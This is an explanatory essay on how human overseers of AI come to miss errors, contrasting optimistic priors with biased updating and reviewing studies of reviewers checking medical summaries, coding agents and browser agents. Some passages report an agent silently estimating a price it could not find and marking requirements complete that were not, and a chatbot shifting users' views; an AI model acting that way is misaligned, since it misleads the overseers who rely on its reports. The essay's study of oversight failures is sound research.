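# Separating prior optimism from biased updating in human overseers of AI

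## Two reasons an overseer may trust an AI too much

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces or does and can accept it, correct it or stop it. Hospitals, software companies and public agencies use this as a safeguard, but it protects people only to the extent that the checker catches the system's errors. Checkers often let errors through, partly because they overestimate the system. They may expect too much of it from the start, or they may give too little weight to the mistakes they see it make.

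Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to turn long discharge letters into short summaries for family doctors, and requires two reviewers to sign every summary. In one summary, the system writes 50 milligrams when the dose in the letter is 5 milligrams. Both reviewers, Maria and Tom, notice that the dose looks high, but decide that the system has probably read the letter correctly and sign.

Maria joined on Monday. Her manager told her that the system almost never makes mistakes, and she has seen none, so she thinks an odd-looking dose is more likely to be an odd prescription than a misreading. Tom has worked with the system since the spring. He began with a fair estimate of how often it would make mistakes, and he has caught five since. He blamed one on a bad scan, two on a doctor's private abbreviations, one on a software version that the hospital has since replaced, and the last on bad luck.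 He has raised his opinion of the system a little after every clean summary but has not lowered it after any of the five errors.

An auditor who opens the file will find a wrong dose and two signatures. Maria reasoned sensibly but started with too much trust in the AI, while Tom started with a reasonable level of trust but disregarded the evidence that should have kept it there.

### The basic terms

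Maria and Tom are overseers, people who check an AI system's outputs or actions and can accept, correct or stop them. The wrong dose is a missed error, a wrong AI output that the overseer accepts.

An overseer's prior is what they believe about the AI's accuracy before seeing its work. It has a mean, which is the accuracy they expect, and a strength, which is how firmly they hold that expectation, measured as the number of past observations it is worth. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the usual way to represent a prior, as a tally of imagined past successes and failures. Nineteen successes and one failure give a mean of 95% and a strength of 20, while 190 successes and 10 failures give the same mean and a strength of 200. Two overseers can therefore give the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, even though one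 would need ten times as much evidence as the other to change that estimate by the same amount.

Updating is changing a belief after new evidence. Researchers usually judge it against Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that determines how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Disconfirming evidence is evidence that the AI is less accurate than the overseer believes, such as Tom's five errors, or that a particular output is wrong, such as the odd-looking dose that cast doubt on one summary.

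Prior optimism, Maria's fault, is having a prior whose mean is above the AI's true accuracy on the task. Biased updating, Tom's fault, is departing from Bayes' rule in a way that keeps belief in the AI too high, especially by underweighting its failures. Tom's updating is asymmetric because he gives the AI's successes and failures different weight. Other people update conservatively, which means they move in the right direction after evidence but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Conservatism alone would not have raised Tom's opinion of the AI, but it makes an opinion that started too high last longer, so an overseer can easily have both faults at once.

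Explaining an error away is sometimes justified. If the hospital really did replace the version that caused one of Tom's five errors, he is right to give that error little weight when he judges the version he uses now. He goes wrong when the explanations are false, or when he looks for them only after failures. Tom excused an error because the scan was bad, but he has never thought to discount a success because the scan was unusually clean.

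### Belief, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers what a person thinks of a machine, how the person feels about it, and whether the person goes along with it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still relies on, separates these. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It places this attitude in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. A belief about the AI's accuracy therefore helps shape trust, and reliance is the behavior that can result.

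Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying on something. Lee and See objected that these definitions would confuse the effects of trust with those of workload, situation awareness and self-confidence, which also affect what people do. In their examples, operators trust a machine but do not use it because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. An overseer can also do the opposite and rely on an AI without fully trusting it. For example, someone with forty summaries left at five o'clock may accept an output that he half believes is wrong.

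Reliance, then, means accepting the AI's output in practice, which is different from believing it is accurate. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's judgment of how likely the automation is to be correct as an especially important component of trust, and cites several earlier studies in which operators accepted advice more readily when they judged it more reliable. But in a classic model that Biswas and colleagues describe, people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. An overseer with a perfectly accurate view of the AI could therefore still defer to it too often because he underrates his own reading of a letter. His signature would look just like Maria's, but neither prior optimism nor biased updating would explain his deference.

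Judging that someone trusts an AI too much also requires a standard to compare that trust with. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust, which would look much like conservative updating to an observer. Another of their terms, functional specificity, is how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's different functions. Maria's manager may have been right about the summaries as a whole and badly wrong about the doses in them, so the definition of prior optimism compares the prior with the AI's accuracy on the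 task at hand.

### Where an overseer's trust comes from

Lee and See's model already included what people bring to the automation, such as a predisposition to trust, and a loop in which people learn from using the automation and adjust their trust. In 2015 Hoff and Bashir sorted these influences into three layers, dispositional, situational and learned, and researchers on robots, cars and AI have used the division since.

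Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system or setting. It is also called propensity to trust, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of driving research, lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust is the trust a person shows in a specific situation at a specific time. According to the same review, it depends on the person's state (self-confidence, for instance), the surroundings, and how the system behaves. Learned trust is what the person has learned about a particular system from past experience or the current interaction.

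The layers line up fairly well with the distinction between prior and updating. A reviewer's disposition and the setting in which she meets the AI help determine what she expects before it has done anything, so they feed the prior. Learned trust is the product of updating. The match is imperfect in two places. First, situational trust depends partly on the system's behavior, which is evidence. Second, *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) divides learned trust into initial learned trust, which rests on what a person knows or hears about a system before using it, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during use. The manager's assurance to Maria belongs to initial learned trust, but it forms part of her prior because she heard it before she saw any of the AI's work. Only dynamic learned trust is updating in the sense that matters for Tom.

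Miller and colleagues also say that the dynamic part of trust is supposed to change to the extent that new information departs from what a person currently expects. If she expects a flawless summary, receiving one should barely affect her trust, while an error should affect it a good deal. Tom doesn't update his trust this way.

An experiment by Miller and colleagues gives some support for keeping the layers separate. A humanoid household robot approached participants twice, and the researchers asked them about their anxiety, their trust and the distance at which they felt comfortable. The results favored treating propensity, initial trust and dynamic trust as distinct but connected. Part of the effect of propensity on initial trust was explained by how anxious people felt at that moment, so disposition and situation seem to shape initial trust together. The result supports the general scheme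 more than any claim about overseers, because reacting to an approaching robot is very different from judging a summary of a medical letter, and a trust rating is not a belief about accuracy.

None of this makes the starting point more important than the updating. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarizes a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that compared influences on trust from the person, the robot and the environment, and found the strongest association for the robot and its performance. People do respond to what they see a machine do, though they may not respond by the right amount.

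### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

In research on automation, automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A related problem, complacency, occurs when an operator stops checking a system because it seems to be working well. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also cite pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320.

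Both names describe behavior without specifying its cause. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. In aviation and monitoring tasks, older automated systems led people to overlook problems the systems failed to flag and to act on incorrect advice. The evidence on AI comes from highly automated tasks and AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and they note that findings on generative AI have accumulated since January 2025. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted toward the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views.

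"Persists" here means that the bias has turned up again with a new technology. Much less is known about whether it lasts in any one person. Bengio and colleagues report that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. They also note that there is little long-term research on sustained use of chatbots, so little is known about the bias in an overseer who has read AI output every working day for two years.

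According to the report, people follow incorrect automated advice either because they overlook signs of an error or because they see the system as superior to their own judgment. The second reason fits Maria, but it also fits Tom, who now trusts the system over his own eye. The report's main experimental example is ambiguous in the same way. In a randomized experiment, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had more favorable attitudes toward AI. The effect of effort could occur without any mistaken belief about the AI, since participants may just have wanted to finish. The link with attitudes does suggest that belief plays a role, but people had formed their attitudes before the experiment, and a favorable attitude may come from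 a lucky guess, sound learning from experience, or years of excusing errors.

An overseer can also trust an AI too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose trust too fast after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues write that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would warrant, and that people may then stop relying even on algorithms that outperform the alternative. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Such an overseer misses few of the AI's errors but rejects much of its correct work. The aim is an accurate belief, and a general instruction to be more suspicious can make an overseer too distrustful.

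### Why the diagnosis matters

Bengio and colleagues mention two kinds of remedy for automation bias. One is to help people form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which addresses the prior. The other is to counter the mental shortcuts that contribute to the bias, such as anchoring on the first suggestion or favoring information that confirms existing beliefs, which comes closer to addressing updating. Their report presents the two side by side, which is reasonable in a general review, but an organization with a limited budget and a particular reviewer has to know which one it needs.

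If the prior is wrong, the hospital can choose reviewers who expect less of the AI, or brief its reviewers better. Had Maria's manager told her how often the system gets doses wrong, she might well have opened the letter again. A better briefing would do little for Tom, who had a fair estimate in the spring and has since talked himself out of it. If the updating is wrong, the hospital has to change how reviewers respond to the errors they find, through training or through feedback that makes a failure hard to excuse. Such training would not help Maria yet, because she does not know of any errors.

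## How both faults can lead to the same belief

A signature on a discharge summary records what an overseer did, so it cannot distinguish Maria's fault from Tom's. Asking each of them how accurate the AI is may not help either, because an inflated starting point and a habit of excusing errors can lead to estimates within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens and which further facts would distinguish the two faults. It also shows that one form of conservatism cannot be detected from any record of a person's estimates.

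### The benchmark for fair updating

An overseer learns too little from errors only by comparison with someone who learns the right amount. For work that is either right or wrong, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard benchmark, the Beta-Bernoulli model. "Bernoulli" refers to an event with two possible outcomes, such as a correct or an incorrect summary. "Beta" refers to the family of curves that represent the overseer's belief, which is spread over every possible accuracy from 0 to 1. The average of the curve is the accuracy she expects, and a narrow curve means she is sure of it. After she has seen some outputs, the accuracy she should expect is

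belief = (nm + c) / (n + c + f)

Here m is the mean of her prior, and n is its strength, measured as a number of imagined past observations. She has seen c correct outputs and f wrong ones. Her prior contributes nm imagined successes, so the numerator is the total number of successes, imagined and real, and the denominator is the total number of outputs.

Each new output moves the belief by a share of the gap between what she expected and what happened. This share is the learning rate. For a fair learner, it equals one divided by the size of the tally, including the new output, so it shrinks as she sees more outputs. With a prior strength of 20, the first output closes 1/21 of the gap and the twenty-first closes 1/41.

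An error can move a trusting overseer's estimate much further than a success does, even if she updates without bias. If she starts out expecting 95% of outputs to be correct, and her prior carries the weight of 20 observations, one error lowers her estimate to 90.5%, while one correct output raises it to only 95.2%.

The benchmark assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same and that the overseer finds out whether each output was right. A new version of the AI would break the first assumption, so a simple tally would no longer be the fair rule.

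### Two overseers with one belief

Suppose the hospital's AI gets 70% of its summaries right. The hospital requires the overseer to check each of the first 20 summaries fully against the original letter, and she finds that 14 are right and 6 are wrong. After that, checking is optional, and she checks a summary closely only if she believes the AI's accuracy is below 80%.

Overseer A, who has the same fault as Maria, starts with a prior that has a mean of 0.95 and a strength of 20. She updates fairly, so her final estimate is (19 + 14) / (20 + 20), or 0.825.

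Overseer B has a milder form of Tom's fault. His prior has a mean of 0.75, which is close to the truth, and the same strength of 20. He counts every success in full but gives each failure a fifth of its proper weight, perhaps because he blames most errors on bad scans. The six failures add 1.2 to his tally, so his final estimate is (15 + 14) / (20 + 14 + 1.2), or 0.824.

Both beliefs are above 0.80, so both overseers stop checking. About 30 of the next 100 summaries will contain errors, and A and B will miss the same ones.

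A would have ended at 0.725 and gone on checking after starting at 0.75, and so would B if he had counted the failures in full. Correcting B's prior alone would not be enough, though. Lowering it to the true figure of 0.70 would leave him at 0.795 after 20 summaries, just low enough to keep him checking. After ten more summaries, with seven successes and three failures, he would be at 0.818 and would stop checking.

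### What further evidence does to each belief

A and B agree only briefly. If the AI keeps getting seven in ten summaries right and the overseers keep hearing the results, their beliefs develop as follows.

| Summaries seen | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.797 |
| 20 | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| 40 | 0.783 | 0.853 |
| 100 | 0.742 | 0.885 |
| 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.917 |

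A's belief starts high and falls, while B's starts lower and rises, and after the twentieth summary they are the same. An auditor who asked only then would find no difference, but one who had also asked at the beginning would see that the two beliefs had changed in opposite directions.

A's belief recovers because her imagined successes are fixed in number. They make up half of her tally after 20 summaries, nearly, but less than 2% of it after 1,000. B's discount is different because he applies it again to every new failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, work out where such a person ends up. If r is the machine's true accuracy, and a person gives successes a weight of s and failures a weight of t, the belief settles at

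rs / (rs + (1 − r)t)

B's belief ends at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.92. His prior does not appear in the formula, so he would have ended at 0.92 if he had started out deeply suspicious of the AI. For A the two weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the true accuracy of 0.70. Tom gives failures no weight, so his belief would climb toward 1 for any AI that is sometimes right.

Enough evidence therefore removes the effect of a wrong prior, but not that of a lasting asymmetry in updating. A strong prior can take a lot of evidence to correct. A's belief falls below 0.80 soon after the thirtieth summary, but if her prior had a strength of 200, this would take more than 300 summaries. She must also hear about the errors, and once she stops checking, she depends on family doctors or auditors to report them. If nobody does, her belief stays at 0.825, or rises if she takes silence as a sign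 of success.

B's pattern may not be the usual one. Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each. Most gave failures more weight than successes. Someone who counted each failure twice would eventually estimate that an AI that is right 70% of the time is right only 54% of the time, and would waste effort checking good work. But the participants rated their trust, not how accurate they believed the drones were, and a drone's missed threat is probably harder to excuse than an odd dose in a medical letter.

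### Why conservatism can look like a firm prior

B's fault shows up in the path of his beliefs because he treats successes and failures differently. Now consider an overseer who underweights both equally. If each output counts with a weight of w, where w is between 0 and 1, her belief is

(nm + wc) / (n + wc + wf)

Dividing the top and the bottom by w leaves the value unchanged and gives

((n/w)m + c) / ((n/w) + c + f)

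This is the formula for fair updating with n/w in place of n, so giving all evidence a weight of w has the same effect as multiplying the strength of the prior by 1/w.

For example, suppose one overseer starts at 0.95 with a strength of 20 and counts every output at half weight. Another starts at 0.95 with a strength of 40 and updates fairly. After the same 20 summaries, the first reaches 26/30 and the second reaches 52/60, both equal to 0.867. Their beliefs also match after every other summary, and both end up at 0.70. Neither a longer record nor a carefully arranged series of successes and failures would distinguish them, because their beliefs depend on the prior strength n and the weight w only through the ratio n/w.

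By the definitions used here, she updates conservatively and he doesn't. He may even have good reason to be firm, such as long experience with a similar system. But nobody could tell from their estimates alone which of them updates conservatively.

Psychologists face the same difficulty. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, point out that when people respond less to evidence than expected, the cause may be conservative updating or a stronger prior than the researchers assumed. They add that researchers usually have not measured people's priors and have instead assumed that they match the figures supplied in the experiment.

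Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials per task. After every trial, participants saw whether the AI had been correct and estimated how accurate it would be in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

That rate depends on how strong each prior was. In their later reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues estimated the strength for 440 of the 720 participant-task pairs, based on how participants had said a single success or failure would change their beliefs. For another 216 pairs, they assumed a strength of 10 observations. If one of those participants really had a prior worth 20 observations and updated fairly, the calculation would make them appear to count evidence at half weight.

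Another reason not to read "half" as a description of how individuals learn is that 67.3% of the reported changes in belief in the reanalysis were exactly zero, while the reports that changed followed the benchmark almost fully. Some of the zeros could reflect rounding or tiredness rather than a failure to learn, but a single constant weight is clearly a simplification.

Only the overall level of the weights is ambiguous. If successes and failures have different weights, their ratio remains in the formula after dividing by the weight of successes. B's path shows that he counts a failure as a fifth of a success, but not whether he counts successes in full. Someone with a prior strength of 10 who counted successes at a half and failures at a tenth would follow the same path. This is fairly good news for an organization that worries about missed errors, because a lasting asymmetry can be detected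 from the path of beliefs. Uniform conservatism can go undetected, but it still lets the belief reach the truth eventually.

### Information that breaks the tie

One way to tell a conservative learner from a firm believer is to find out how sure they are. After 20 summaries, the half-weight overseer has a tally of 30 and the firm one has a tally of 60. Their curves have the same average, 0.867, but the half-weight overseer's is wider. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the belief is spread, is about six percentage points, compared with about four for the firm overseer's. Asking people directly how strong their prior is, if they can say, also helps separate the two.

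Howe and colleagues used this idea in an experiment with a bag of red and blue chips. In the main condition, 107 people drew a histogram of what they thought the share of red chips might be, then saw five chips and drew another. A histogram shows much more than an average does. Two people may both expect a third of the chips to be red, one because he thinks the bag is nearly all one color and the other because he thinks it is mixed. If both update without bias, one red chip would move the first person's estimate above 0.7 but the second's only to 0.43. The drawings also show how much weight people give to evidence, because a conservative learner draws a lower peak than Bayes' rule implies.

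About half of the participants gave the chips less than their full weight. But the final histograms of about half were also best explained by their having ignored their own starting histogram almost completely. People therefore do not always use the prior they state. If A ignored hers and went by the 14 successes in 20, her estimate would already be 0.70, and her optimism would have done little lasting harm. In a later experiment, Howe and colleagues found that 26% of people almost completely disregarded a prior that the experimenters had supplied, compared with 44% of those who had to come up with their own. Maria got her prior from her manager, so she may be less likely to ignore it than she would a guess of her own.

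Whether B is biased depends on what he thinks a failure means as well as on how certain he is. If he sincerely believed that four out of five reported errors come from bad scans, he would discount failures much as he does now, but his mistake would be his belief about the scans.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, shows that almost any way of updating is compatible with Bayes' rule if people may hold mistaken ideas about the information they receive. This is true even if an analyst can observe perfectly what a large group believes before and after receiving it. For instance, everyone in a group might start out 50% sure that an AI is reliable and end up 90% sure. This looks like wishful thinking, since fair learners should not be able to count on good news. Yet they would all have applied Bayes' rule correctly if they had thought that bad news was equally likely and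 would have lowered their confidence to 10%. Their only mistake would be about how often bad news comes.

In Molavi's argument, "prior" has a wider meaning than it does for overseers here, because it includes beliefs about the evidence as well as the AI's accuracy. Updating can still be tested if people know how often each kind of signal occurs, because their average belief afterward must then equal their average belief before. The group that moved from 50% to 90% fails this test. Molavi also cites work by Bohren and Hauser that adds another check, using people's forecasts of their own future beliefs. For example, B could say in advance how far a confirmed error would lower his opinion of the AI, and his supervisor could compare this with what happened.

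Experimenters often avoid this problem by using signals whose reliability the participants know. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe studies in which a message is true with a stated probability, so there is a correct amount for participants to change their minds. They note that such messages are unlike most information people encounter. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent would be an error whose cause someone else has already established. If B knows that the scan was clean and still discounts the error, he can no longer attribute the error to a bad scan.

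An overseer who wants the AI to do well can be just as hard to distinguish from one who expects it to. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, under one natural way of modeling such wishes, for every person who has them there is a Bayesian with a different prior who would hold the same beliefs after any signal. Under this model, comparing how people with different priors respond to the same information reveals nothing about their motives, even over many rounds.

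### When the discount depends on the belief

B discounts failures by the same amount whatever he thinks of the AI. More worryingly, people may discount failures because they already think well of the AI. Their optimistic prior would then reduce the effect of evidence that would otherwise eventually outweigh it.

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model this process, which they call confirmatory bias. A person starts undecided between two hypotheses, for example about which of two pupils is smarter. They then receive a series of signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ (theta), between one half and one. Once they lean toward one hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as a signal for it with probability q. They never misread signals in its favor. They are unaware of the misreadings and apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they think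 they have seen.

If θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5, three quarters of the signals contradict the wrong hypothesis, but a person who leans toward that hypothesis misreads half of those as support. They perceive 37.5% of all signals as contradicting the hypothesis and 62.5% as supporting it, so they grow more confident in it even though most of the signals contradict it.

In general, someone who leans the wrong way perceives support with a probability of (1 − θ) + qθ. A false belief can become permanent when this is greater than one half, which happens when

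q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

For θ = 0.75, the threshold is one third. A person who misreads contrary signals no more often than that will always find the truth eventually, but one who misreads them more often may end up certain of something false, even after unlimited signals.

Without misreading, a person would eventually recover from a bad starting belief, but misreading can make its effect permanent. With θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5, a person who starts out undecided has a 13% chance of ending up permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis. If the person starts out 75% confident in the wrong hypothesis, the chance is 48%.

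Weak signals make a wrong belief more likely to last. If θ is 0.551, each signal is barely better than a coin toss, and a person who starts out only 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis and misreads a third of contrary signals has nearly an 80% chance of never giving it up. Rabin and Schrag themselves question whether people pay attention to feedback this weak, but an overseer who reads long summaries quickly may get feedback that is little better.

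The model also makes two simplifying assumptions about how people misread evidence. A person is equally likely to misread a signal whether they are slightly or almost completely convinced, and when they misread contrary evidence, they take it as support instead of merely overlooking it. Rabin and Schrag expect their general conclusions to hold if either assumption is changed.

A small change to B's habit shows the effect in the hospital example. Suppose an overseer with a prior mean of 0.75 and a strength of 20 counts failures fully while he believes the AI is less than 80% accurate, but gives them a fifth of their weight once he believes it is more accurate than that. If the 14 correct summaries come first, his estimate rises to 0.853, he discounts the six failures that follow, and he ends at 0.824. If the failures come first, his estimate falls to 0.577, and the successes raise it to only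 0.725. He stops checking in the first case and keeps checking in the second, although the evidence is the same.

Neither A nor the original B would behave like this, since both add up a tally, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Changing the order of the evidence can therefore reveal a discount that depends on belief, but not a constant one.

Little and Nunnari built two political experiments on this principle. In one, participants learned which party's members supported a ballot proposition either before or after they saw other information about it, and the order made no difference. In the other, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, stated willingness to vote for the proposition was about 7% higher among those arguing for it than among those arguing against it. When they knew their side from the start, the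 difference was nearly 12%. If this carries over to AI, an overseer who also has to defend the system to colleagues may be at more risk of biased updating than one who only judges its work.

The classic evidence for confirmatory bias comes from situations that call for interpretation. Rabin and Schrag recount an experiment by Darley and Gross in which 70 students judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Students given information suggesting that she came from a well-off family put her at a grade level of 4.29 on average, while those given information suggesting that she came from a poor one put her at 3.90. Other students received the same background information and then watched a video in which she answered questions with mixed success. Their ratings were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

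A difference in priors would not produce this under the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark, because fair learners with equally strong priors move closer together as they see the same evidence. A would start 20 percentage points above a fair overseer with a prior of 0.75, but after 20 summaries the gap would be only 10 points. The students' ratings suggest that their first impressions changed how they interpreted what the girl did. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues report something similar in financial advice, where their model and experimental data indicate that clients use unclear signals to confirm their first impression of an adviser.

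Clear feedback leaves less room for biased interpretation. Rabin and Schrag expect a teacher to be more biased in judging an ambiguous answer than in marking a multiple-choice test. Similarly, an overseer can hardly misread a dose of 50 milligrams as correct when the letter beside it lists 5, but he can more easily decide that a missing warning was unimportant.

Rabin and Schrag also distinguish misreading evidence from ignoring it. Someone with a firm opinion may stop paying attention to new information, which can be consistent with Bayes' rule, especially if paying attention takes effort. They cite an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who began with a slightly blurred one. An overseer whose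 belief does not change after the AI makes an error may have excused the error or never noticed it.

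## First establish that the overseer saw the evidence

Before blaming a missed error on an overseer's prior or updating, an investigator has to show that the overseer saw the evidence. Tom caught five errors and excused all of them. If he had caught none, his opinion of the AI would have risen in much the same way without his excusing anything. Likewise, a reviewer who never looked at the odd dose would have signed the summary whatever she believed about the AI.

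An overseer who accepts a wrong output will usually count it as a right one. If the AI's true accuracy is r and he catches a share d of its errors, the accuracy he appears to observe is

1 − (1 − r)d

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an overseer gives full weight to every failure he notices but notices only 27% of them. If nobody corrects him, fair updating will bring his estimate of the AI's accuracy to 92%, the same figure overseer B reached by discounting failures. The first overseer's estimates would suggest a biased learner, although he has learned correctly from what he saw.

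### Looking, and looking in the right place

Sometimes the overseer never inspects the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. A log will show this if it records whether the reviewer opened the original letter before signing. It is harder to tell whether someone who did open the letter looked for the right thing.

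*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python as they supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each participant had the agent write six short functions, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made a set of automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Participants could hand over the work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

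The researchers separated three things that people often lump together as "oversight". Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough participants felt. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for a function that merged overlapping class times to 75% for one that added up charges, yet average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on every task. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different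 tasks. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced each task through the participants' messages, tests and edits, which shows where the 43 failures occurred.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the mandatory checks alone | 6 |
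| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, so they cannot have given that evidence too little weight. Only the five who misread the evidence might have updated on it in a biased way, and some of them may just not have understood it. Prior optimism could have contributed to more of the failures, because people who expect good code have less reason to test it hard. But haste or not knowing what to test would lead to the same weak checks.

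The researchers could make this breakdown because they had planted the defects and knew what would reveal each one. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds, so a test with a charge and an equal refund would give the wrong balance. A hospital could do something similar with a seeded error, a mistake that a supervisor plants in a summary and removes before the summary leaves the hospital. If the supervisor plants a wrong dose, the log should show whether the reviewer opened the page of the letter that lists the dose.

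Other records are less informative than one might expect. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze, and those who caught a defect fixed their eyes on fewer points per minute than those who missed one, but the difference was reversed among the 16 who did both. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the two outcomes, but time did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. On the defects they fixed, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a log of only clicks and keystrokes could make a careful reviewer look idle. Gaze data might still show whether a reviewer ever looked at the dose, though a person can look at a number without taking it in.

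A surer method is to ask for something the reviewer cannot copy from the AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes tasks that a person can complete by repeating the AI's verdict from tasks that require actually checking. For example, a reviewer who has to enter the dose from the letter before seeing the summary must at least find the dose.

Overseers can also look carefully in the wrong place. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of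 the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They had judged its plan and missed an error in how it carried the plan out.

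For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list and linked each item to the agent's record of its actions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, but with only 12 people, that difference is too small to mean much. They found errors faster with it, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. Many had checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

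Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements added to this false confidence. The marks followed the agent's own record, so a requirement it wrongly recorded as complete also got one. An overseer who grows more trusting after seeing a row of check marks has received no independent evidence that the work is right, so an investigator judging how that overseer updates should not count the marks as successes.

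### Having the skill to recognize an error

A reviewer may see a wrong dose and not know it is wrong. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, so the exact rates are uncertain. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, and experience with AI agents, as opposed to programming, made no detectable difference. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that extended use of automation weakens the skills that oversight depends on, so a reviewer who passed a test when she was hired might not pass it now.

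The direct test is to have the overseer judge the same item without the AI's answer. If she gets it wrong, she may lack the skill, and her trust in the AI isn't needed to explain the error. If she gets it right but accepts the AI's wrong answer when she sees it, she has the skill, and something about working with the AI kept her from using it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses radiology data of this kind. Clinicians diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI's output, at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember the cases. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone got 14. The clinician also spent about a third less time per case with the AI. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything about this clinician, but with more cases the comparison would show how much of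 their own skill a clinician still applies when given the AI's output.

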